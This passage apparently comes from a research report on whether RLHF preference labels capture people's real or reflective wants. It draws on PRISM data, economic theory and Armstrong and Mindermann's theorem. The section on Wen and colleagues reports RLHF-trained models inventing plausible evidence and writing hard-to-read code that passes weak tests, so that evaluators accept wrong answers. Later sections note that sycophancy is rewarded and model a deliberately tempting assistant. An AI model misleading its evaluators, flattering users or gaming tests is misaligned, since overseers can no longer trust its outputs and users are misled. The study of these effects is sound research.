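Annotators' overall impression of a response can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but no more likely to be false. Annotators still marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge its facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a general opinion of a response, which then influences the errors they see in it. Asking for separate ratings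 of accuracy and tone may therefore not produce independent ratings.

### Evaluators paid to be right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators a direct reason to want the correct answer. On a reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The 35 evaluators saw passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), each with a question, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students could run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program worked.

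The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On items that both versions got wrong, the evaluators accepted these shares of the wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
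| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's code became harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write. Evaluators spent as much time on these programs as on programs written before RLHF, or slightly more.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of the training half of this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. A model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.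 They repeated the training for the reward model based on general preferences, using the full text, a newer language model and room for it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

They tested only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the human study. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

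The less disputed half of the study matters more for the second premise. The evaluators could consult the passage and had money at stake, yet they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions from a model that had not yet been trained with RLHF. Their three-minute limit was tight for a text of that length, but annotators who work quickly are under similar pressure.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests that references can have the same effect as a confident tone. Evaluators judged answers over three rounds and tended to treat dense information and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They missed factual errors and contradictions hidden by the detail. Even when their scores were unanimous, they gave different reasons for them, so agreement on a label does not show that annotators wanted the same thing.

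A developer can correct some false beliefs by giving annotators more time or access to sources, or by collecting feedback after the outcome is known. These measures don't help if the belief is about the system rather than the response.

### Beliefs about what the system can do

An annotator may choose a response because of what she expects an AI system to do with her feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland to its destination. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. Someone who prefers the inland road may care more about safety than speed, or may only doubt that the car can stay on the cliff road.

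The researchers tested whether such beliefs affect labels by showing participants 15 pairs of simulated driving videos. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error. Before seeing the pairs, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

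The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. After attention checks and random removals to balance the groups, the analysis covers only 138 of 259 participants, 46 in each group. It includes only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can shift labels, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

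Dandekar and colleagues also tested how such beliefs affect training. They simulated an agent crossing a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and varied how often it moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, labels from a simulated annotator who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, while labels from an annotator who assumed random moves half the time led to only 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels from an annotator who knew this led to a better return than labels from one who assumed no random moves (−7.36 against −8.45). Correct beliefs did not always give the best result, however, because an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did best with labels from an annotator who assumed it never did.

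The researchers also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified case with noiseless labels. Suppose the annotator's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best training result. The agent's expected return then falls short of the best achievable return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the shortfall can be up to ten times the misjudgement.

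Participants in this study didn't judge a chatbot, but a similar problem could easily arise when people do. An annotator might prefer "ask a lawyer about the lease" to detailed legal advice because she distrusts the model's legal knowledge. If the model improves, training on her old label will still reward caution she no longer wants.

### Why more choices do not settle the matter

Given enough observations, it might seem possible to work out both what annotators want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function R, which specifies how much the person wants each outcome. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes.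 Together they produce a policy π, a full account of what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can be as irrational as necessary. Take an annotator who always picks the longer answer:

| What she wants | How she turns her wants into choices |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks what she wants. |
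| Good answers | She mistakes length for quality. |
| Short answers | She always picks the opposite of what she wants. |
| Nothing in particular | She clicks on the longer answer out of habit. |

All four descriptions predict the same click on every pair, so more labels would not distinguish between them. But an assistant built on the first description should write at length, while one built on the third should be as brief as possible.

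The developer could run a better experiment by warning the annotator that the longer answer is padded and seeing whether she switches. If she does, then she does not always want length, but several explanations would fit her new behaviour. She may want good answers and have needed the warning to recognise one. She may want long answers unless somebody disapproves, or she may want to please the experimenter. Most people would find the first explanation the most plausible, but they would be relying on their knowledge of people as well as on her clicks.

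Asking her does not avoid the problem either. Her answer, "I wanted the accurate one", is also behaviour, and an observer who relies on it has to assume that she is being honest and knows her own reasons. Some participants in Wu's experiment explained choices they had not made, which shows that the second assumption can fail.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help when inferring what someone wants from their choices. They use a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

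If a planner and a reward function fit a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function reproduces that behaviour. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A trivial explanation, that the person wants to do whatever she does and always does what she wants, is nearly as simple as the behaviour. Simplicity therefore favours an explanation in which nobody ever makes a mistake. Another explanation of almost the same length is that she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.

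Reversing an explanation of someone's choices makes it only slightly more complex. If "she wants good answers and pursues them imperfectly" fits, so does "she wants bad answers and pursues the opposite of what she wants". The second adds only two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one in front of the planner.

The simplest explanation for the annotator who picks longer answers is the first row of the table, that she wants length, because it requires only a definition of length. The explanation that she wants quality and mistakes length for it may well be true, but it also requires a definition of quality, which would take many more lines of code and change none of the predicted clicks.

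Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is always more complex than the trivial ones. They argue that a realistic account of human error must include a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or wine, and that cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as an error. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is very short. The theorems apply to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs.

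### The assumption already built into RLHF

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions may be sensible, but nobody can derive them from observed choices alone.

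RLHF contains an assumption of this kind. The Bradley-Terry model treats annotators' mistakes as random, so any systematic pattern in their choices goes into the reward. Suppose annotators see pairs in which one answer is longer. When the longer answer is also the better one, they pick it 90% of the time. When it is the worse one, they still pick it 60% of the time. If length adds L to an answer's reward and quality adds Q, then

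L + Q = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

L − Q = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

which gives L = 1.30 and Q = 0.90. The fitted model treats length as something annotators want, and want more than quality.

A developer who thinks that length merely misled the annotators could set L to zero and keep Q. The corrected model would predict that annotators pick the better answer 71% of the time, whichever is longer. The data are the same in both cases. The developer decides whether L is a want or a mistake, and several assumptions could support treating it as a mistake:

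- People who ask questions generally want correct and useful answers, and want length only as a means to them.
- A choice that someone takes back after learning a relevant fact was a mistake.
- Choices made with enough time and reliable sources count for more than hurried ones.
- What annotators say they want is evidence of what they want.

These assumptions can conflict. An annotator might say she wants short answers but still pick long ones after an hour of study, because the extra detail turned out to be useful. The second and third assumptions then support the long answers, while the fourth supports the short ones.

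Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is easy to overstate. A developer can safely rule out the explanation that annotators want bad answers and choose against their own wishes. The practical difficulty is that several reasonable explanations can remain. An annotator may choose a detailed answer because she values detail or because the detail impressed her, and a developer would build a different assistant in each case.

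### Correcting choices for error

Welfare economists face the same difficulty when they advise governments on pensions or food labels. Many have tried to set aside mistaken choices and use the rest as the main evidence of what is good for people.

In 1977, John Harsanyi distinguished between a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, and her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He thought only true preferences should count in judging her welfare.

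*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), by John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, lists five conditions under which choices are poor evidence of a person's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by third parties, and consequences that arrive much later. Annotators choose actively, but several of the other conditions apply to their work. They judge complex answers on unfamiliar subjects, and an answer that contains persuasive claims about its own merits is somewhat like an advertisement.

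Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. The analyst records each choice along with any circumstances that might affect it, such as the order of the options or a deadline. Option A counts as clearly better than B only if the person never picks B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. If the person's choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the two options. The analyst may be able to resolve the conflict by excluding choices made in circumstances where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

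Suppose an annotator picks a confident but false answer after three minutes, then picks a hesitant but true one after checking a reference book. Because her choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel's method initially does not rank the two answers. If a memory test shows that she had misread the confident answer the first time, the analyst can discard that choice and conclude that the true answer is better for her. The analyst still has to make a normative assumption about what counts as misunderstanding, but the method makes that assumption explicit.

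Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to this programme in 2016 because, in their view, it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists try to remove the shell's errors and recover what the inner agent wants, but psychologists have no evidence that such an agent exists. Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer with perfect information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. He may still want cake more when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit more when the fruit is. He makes no mistake in either case, so correcting errors would not show which he really prefers.

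The objection is weaker when an annotator has a clear aim but gets a fact wrong. Wen's evaluators were trying to find the right answer, and anyone can check whether they did, so a developer can correct their labels without imagining an error-free version of them. The objection is much stronger for the tone of the café replies. The woman may understand both replies perfectly and still want kindness after a bad day and bluntness after a good one. A developer would then have no fact about her that justifies discarding either choice as a mistake.

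Sugden proposes judging institutions by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, even if their wants change, instead of estimating what people would choose without error. For an AI assistant, this would favour letting the woman set how blunt it should be and change the setting whenever she likes. It would not protect her from false claims stated confidently, because she can ask for accuracy and still be unable to recognise it.

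## What people say they want compared with what they reward

A setting for bluntness helps the café owner only if she can say how blunt she wants an assistant to be. The third premise similarly assumes that the preference behind a label matches what the annotator says she wants. Researchers can test this with PRISM, whose participants described their priorities before they rated any responses. How well the ratings match the stated priorities depends heavily on how researchers measure the qualities people say they care about.

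### From words on a page to a verdict

The café owner infers that a reply about a lease is honest because it gives a figure for the rent, has a blunt tone and opens with "to be frank". That impression then influences her verdict. Psychologists call this account the lens model, because the reader perceives a quality such as honesty only through such cues. Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgement in 1955. Cues and qualities rarely match one-to-one. Length can make a reply seem both informative and thoughtful, while an impression of honesty may come from tone, detail or both.

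Researchers estimate how much each cue affects a person's judgments by asking her to judge many items whose cues vary, then running a regression. Psychologists have compared these estimates with the weights people report for themselves, and the two match only partly. A mismatch can mean that the person doesn't know what influences her. But she may also judge inconsistently, or the researcher may have measured the wrong cue, such as blunt openings when she said she valued honesty.

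In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report what caused their judgements. When asked for a reason, people rely on a theory of what would sensibly influence such a judgement, so their reports are accurate when that theory happens to be right. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

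Annotators' explanations of their choices can be accurate but limited. An annotator who says "I chose it because it was helpful" may describe her impression correctly without knowing which features of the text created that impression.

### What raised ratings in PRISM

Chen and colleagues looked for the cues that PRISM participants rewarded. They analysed 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 responses to opening prompts. They compared each response only with the others in the same conversation, so a generous rater or an easy question could not account for the differences. The regression also adjusted for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen.

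A computer measured twelve features of each response. Seven corresponded to the qualities in the survey. For example, the researchers measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, helpfulness by how close the response was in meaning to the prompt, and safety by counting cautionary phrases such as "seek professional help". The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length and formatting.

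| Feature | Quality in the survey | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | Safety | +0.05 |

A standard deviation here is the typical amount by which a feature varied between responses to the same prompt. Even the figure for length is modest, since the best and worst responses in a conversation were typically 52 points apart on the 100-point scale. Which model wrote a response and where the response appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

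On average, participants rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100, yet cautionary phrases made almost no difference to how they rated replies. They may still have been sincere, because counting these phrases doesn't show whether the caution suited the question. Advice to see a doctor is welcome in a reply about chest pain but tiresome in one about a sore thumb.

The result for length also needs careful interpretation because PRISM's answers were short, and a slightly longer one may have had room for an example. Participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names had almost no association with that perception. A regression on text features cannot show whether participants rewarded length because longer responses looked informative, because they were more informative, or both.

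In later turns, both responses came from the same model, so differences between models could not affect people's choices. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening turn to predict which response people would prefer. These predictions were correct in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, so the pattern persisted but was weak.

### Whether people reward what they say matters

Chen and colleagues' main question was whether people who care more about a quality also reward it more. They let the weight on each quality depend on the participant's survey answers:

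weight = β + γS

Here β is the average weight and S is how important the participant said the quality was. The researchers measured S relative to the participant's other answers because many people rated nearly everything as important. If γ is zero, how important someone says a quality is does not help predict how strongly they reward it.

In the test they had planned, the average γ across the seven text measures was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so they could not distinguish it from zero. They then added two other ways of measuring each quality and put all three in the same regression:

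| How the researchers measured the quality | Average γ |
|---|---|
| The text feature chosen to represent it | 0.00 |
| A combination of all twelve features, weighted to predict how participants perceived the quality | 0.33 |
| How other participants perceived the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

Suppose people generally see one model as one standard deviation safer than another. A participant whose priority for safety is one standard deviation higher than someone else's would then give the safer model a lead about 0.85 points larger. This effect is small on a 100-point scale but clearly different from zero.

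For each model, the last measure averages other people's views of the replies they had chosen as best. The figure of 0.85 therefore shows that people who prioritise safety tend to like the models that others find safe, but not that they can recognise whether an individual reply is safe.

Stated priorities seem to contain information about particular qualities. A model with a good reputation for one quality usually has a good reputation for all of them, so the researchers checked whether the result reflected only a general sense of which models are better. When they removed this shared component, an average effect of 0.29 remained. When they paired each priority with other participants' views of the wrong quality, such as a priority for safety with perceived creativity, the average effect fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis.

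The effect was largest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43). It was only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.29, for whether a response reflects the participant's values, so the survey item closest to this report's subject showed no detectable match. One likely reason is that other people's perceptions are a poor guide to this quality, since a reply that reflects one participant's religion may offend someone of another religion.

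### Four explanations for the mismatch

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for a weak link between priorities and ratings, which can all be true at once:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know what they reward. | Priorities did not predict the weights on text measures. | Priorities did predict whose responses people rated highly. |
| The researchers measured the wrong things. | Most text measures barely tracked participants' own perceptions. | No independent judge assessed whether responses were accurate or safe. |
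| Averages are more reliable than single measurements. | The views of many people about a model contain less noise than a feature of one response. | Part of the effect was specific to particular qualities. |
| What people want depends on the request. | Length raised ratings by 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. | Variation between requests does not explain why the match depends on the measure. |

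The data show that people have at least some idea what they reward, and that a single slider cannot capture preferences that change with the request. But the data cannot separate the effect of poor measurement from the advantage of averaging, because other people's perceptions of a model are both closer to what participants meant and less noisy than a count of phrases. The combination of twelve features might have helped, since it varies from one response to the next, but it predicted perceptions so poorly that its result of 0.33 is statistically indistinguishable from either of the other two.

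The comparison of the three measures is exploratory because the researchers added it after writing their plan. The test they had planned found no match. All the results are associations in PRISM's 2023 data. Learning whether length itself raises ratings would require varying it while keeping the substance of the responses the same.

### Asking about the cue itself

The café owner might not be able to say how much length affects her idea of a helpful answer, but still find it easy to say "that was too long". Chen and colleagues used rules to search the comments that PRISM participants wrote after their conversations. They found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% for shorter ones. Both figures are underestimates, because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder identified.

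Participants who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. A one-standard-deviation difference in the balance of requests for shorter and longer answers was associated with a 0.78-point difference in the weight on length. The link was nearly as strong when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants were not just describing ratings they had just given. Strangely, comments about a conversation showed no detectable link with the weight on length in that same conversation. The relative priorities from the survey did not predict the weight on length.

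Participants' ratings of how much each quality had contributed to their choice followed how they perceived the chosen response, with a standardised association of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The association with the measured features was 0.03 or less once the researchers accounted for perceptions. A developer who reads "I chose it because it was factual" therefore learns how the response appeared to the annotator but not what made it appear that way. Even the link with perceptions may be inflated, because participants answered both sets of nearly identical questions together and may have wanted their answers to look consistent.

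### Why personal information barely helps

If people differ in what they reward, a developer should be able to predict their choices better by learning about each of them. Chen and colleagues started from a model that used the same weights for everybody. For an average participant, it predicted the order of 65.8% of response pairs in conversations it had not seen. They then added different kinds of information:

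| Addition | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The participant's comments on length and other concrete features | +0.13 |
| The models whose responses the participant had liked before | +0.13 |
| The participant's survey priorities, applied to the text measures | −0.23 |
| Demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible statistical model | +1.11 |

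Adding the most helpful personal information corrected about 13 in every 10,000 predictions. Even this improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers tried twelve additions and did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

Participants differed in how much weight they gave to length. On a scale that corrects for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, roughly one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. But half the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to identify which people these were. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed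 that a correlation this low is expected with so little data, even if stable differences exist.

Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for fiction. Sixty readers described their reading habits and tastes, then chose between texts in 100 pairs of short creative pieces, and their descriptions were of limited use for modelling their choices. But a reader's choices can be informative. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), researchers trained a separate model on each reader's judgements and sorted the readers into two groups by the features that mattered to them. General readers mostly fell into one group while literature students were spread across both, although the researchers had not used information about expertise to form the groups.

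### Personalised models in front of real people

Predicting old choices tests personalisation indirectly. In *PRISM-X*, 530 former PRISM participants from 52 countries talked with personalised and ordinary models in September 2025 without knowing which was which. The researchers built most of the models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open model from Meta. They tuned one version on the pooled ratings of PRISM participants and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. They left another version untuned but put a description of the participant in its prompt.

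| Version | Share of participants' first choices | Later rating, relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the benefit came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general. Tuning to each participant added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

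The poor result for descriptions is weak evidence against people's accounts of themselves, because nobody tested stated wishes alone. Some descriptions contained only demographic details, and others were profiles in which GPT-4o had mixed demographics and stated wishes with past choices. The versions that used descriptions also wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters in the first turn compared with 355 for the tuned versions. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, they could no longer detect a disadvantage for the descriptions in participants' choices and rankings, though the individually tuned version still beat the ordinary model.

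Participants also rewarded traits other than length. The researchers had a language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. At equal length, each extra point for specific, concrete content was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, and each extra point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, with a rating 2.25 points higher.

Even the results for what people reward depend on the measure. Participants' ratings and their bids, the amounts they said they would pay for each model, gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Their ratings, rankings and bids agreed with their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to it, only 30% to 39% of the time, where chance would give about 25% with four models. Someone may write a lot because she enjoys the conversation or because she is trying to correct a model that misunderstood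 her.

### Finding rewards nobody thought to look for

Chen and colleagues chose their twelve features in advance and could have missed others that matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for features automatically. They converted both responses in a pair to embeddings and subtracted one from the other. A neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to represent each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, based on examples, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred when length was held constant.

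They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Using an average of four features per pair, they achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting tended to win across datasets. On LMArena, a public website where people vote between answers from two models, headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points.

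Jokes and informal language helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in PRISM and in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. On controversial topics, PRISM participants marked responses down by 8 points for asserting firm opinions and by 14 points for declining to express any opinion. They seem to have wanted responses that engaged with the topic with some balance, a preference that a slider for "safety" or "values" would not reveal.

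Annotators' choices can be mistaken for their values. In Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset with annotators in five countries, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. The annotators may still have cared about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Someone who asks for birthday present ideas may dislike a lecture on packaging and still recycle at home. A reward model trained on these choices could nevertheless learn to avoid sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

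Annotators' explanations contain some of this information. For 5,000 pairs from the same dataset, a language model checked whether the annotator's written reason matched any of the four features most relevant to the pair. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four unrelated features. That is more insight than one might expect from Nisbett and Wilson's argument, but a match does not prove that the feature caused the choice, since the annotator and the program may both be describing the same visible difference.

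Movva and colleagues also had more success with personalisation when they limited it to one concrete feature. Most annotators disliked paragraphs where a bulleted list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Learning this one preference from up to 16 conversations per person improved predictions by up to 1.1 points on a 100-point measure of ranking accuracy. This gain isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 0.13, because the datasets and measures differ, but it suggests that a developer can learn a clear-cut layout preference from a moderate amount of data.

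### Criteria that resist description

Some of the gap may exist because people judge by standards that nobody can fully put into words. An editor can recognise a gripping story without being able to write a rule for producing one. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how common this is. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, which people had made in ordinary life and work rather than in response to a researcher's questions. The judgements included upvotes on stories and jokes, decisions to accept academic papers, and merged changes to software.

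The researchers built three kinds of model to predict the judgements. One used only checks that a computer program can perform. Another added criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third learned directly from the texts and the judgements as well. They scored each by the probability that it would rank a preferred text above one that was not preferred, so guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the model with written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The written criteria therefore captured

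(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of the preference that the full model could predict.

Across the 42 tasks, written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in most tasks on code, mathematics, journalism and law. The share was lower, between about 61% and 85%, for humour, creative writing and academic review. Choices by expert editors and juries were the easiest to put into words, and votes by large communities were the hardest. Two annotators examined texts that scored higher under the full model than under the written criteria, and often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea.

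The remaining share may reflect more than good taste, because a model trained on votes can also learn that people upvote whatever appears at a busy time of day. Spangher and colleagues searched for such irrelevant predictors and removed their influence where they could. They also estimated how much undiscovered criteria might add. A gap remained on nearly every task. They claim to have ruled out several other explanations for this gap, but not to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge.

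Their study has limited bearing on preference labels. A language model proposed and applied most of the criteria, so "articulable" here means only that a machine could use the description, and the people who voted may not have been able to state it. Few of the texts resemble a chatbot's answer to a personal question. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that a criterion people don't state must be a bias.

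### Which side of the gap to trust

People can easily idealise their priorities when they state them. PRISM participants could rate accuracy, fluency and helpfulness as nearly essential without trading one for another, but when they choose between two responses, they may have to accept less of one quality to get more of another. They also gave their ratings for AI models in general, before they had a particular request in mind. Someone who values creativity may not need it when asking how to descale a kettle.

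Stated preferences can be steadier than ratings. In *PRISM-X*, 92.0% of returning participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted a model to behave still fitted them. Although it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words, the same people's ratings may change within days.

None of these studies can show whether people's statements or their choices are the better guide in general, because none of the datasets independently records what would have served each person best. The answer probably depends on why the two differ. When an annotator says she wants accuracy but picks a confident falsehood, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest can easily happen, her statement is the better guide. But her choices may be the only evidence of what rhythm she likes in a story, and a developer who relied only on her stated criteria would train the assistant to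 write stories she finds flat.

Length could resemble either case, depending on whether people prefer longer answers because they contain more useful content or because they look thorough. A developer can investigate by asking people about length directly, since their comments on it do predict their ratings, and by comparing how they rate padded answers and informative answers of the same length.

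Developers sometimes have reasons to overrule both stated and revealed preferences. LMArena's voters penalised refusals by 31 points, often choosing an unsafe answer over a correct refusal of a toxic request. They may have wanted what they chose, and some would probably have said so. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, and there was no measurable loss on other tests. The reversed labels recorded the researchers' judgement of what an assistant should refuse rather than the voters' preferences.

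*PRISM-X* participants found it more acceptable for a system to learn about them from stated preferences or deliberate ratings (an average of 74.2 out of 100) than from inferences based on sources such as chat history or psychological traits (52.5). Stated preferences were among the most acceptable sources, although in PRISM they hardly improved predictions. A company that cares only about predicting the next click therefore has little reason to ask users what they want. It has more reason to ask if users are entitled to a say in how the assistant treats them. Asking also lets them object when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from their clicks.

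## Approval in the moment compared with endorsement on reflection

A user may object to what an assistant has learned from her clicks because she disapproves of her own behaviour. A month after signing the lease, the café owner might wish the assistant had ignored her taste for encouragement. The third premise covers this case too, because it also requires a label to agree with what the annotator would endorse on reflection. Preference datasets rarely record whether annotators later change their minds, so most of the evidence comes from studies of how people rate agreeable assistants and how those assistants affect them.

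### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wishes he acted on some other desire, while the other is content to act on the craving. Both take the drug, so an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell them apart.

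The café owner's wish for comfort is a first-order desire. If she would rather be someone who wants the truth about her plans, her second-order desire conflicts with her label. If she thinks she needs some comfort after a hard week, her second-order desire is consistent with the label and supports it. A considered preference requires the person to endorse the desire behind it, as well as information and time.

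If she had picked the comforting reply because she believed its praise, her choice would have been based on a false belief, and information alone would be enough to correct it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, however, already knows all the relevant facts and still acts against his own wishes.

The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order desires (desires about one's own desires) should have any special authority, since they are only more desires and a person could have third-order desires that oppose them. Similarly, an AI developer who favours considered preferences has to explain why a rater's judgement on reflection should count for more than their approval in the moment.

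### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl because he concludes that the guest loves crisps, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

In their model, each user of a platform has two selves. As she scrolls through posts or videos, her impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one automatically. If not, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform at all, knowing that the impulsive self may keep her there too long. The model has four main quantities:

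- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps her for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. This gives

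expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away.

The same arithmetic can describe a chat assistant. Suppose each exchange is worth 1.5 to the café owner's reflective self, her time is worth 1, and q is 0.8. A developer then raises p by making the replies more flattering and ending each one with a tempting offer to continue.

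| Version of the assistant | p | q | Exchanges per session | Reflective benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more tempting | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Most tempting | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| More useful, no more tempting | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |

As the assistant becomes more tempting, the user uses it more but benefits less, until she suddenly stops using it. She has six exchanges with the first tempting version and six with the more useful one, so a developer who saw only usage could not tell which change had helped her.

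Temptation can be good in this model, because what tempts the impulsive self may also please the reflective self. Suppose the value of each exchange rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Her benefit is then highest when p is 0.5, where she has six exchanges and a total benefit of 3.5. Her usage peaks when p is about 0.86, where she has almost eleven exchanges and gets no benefit.

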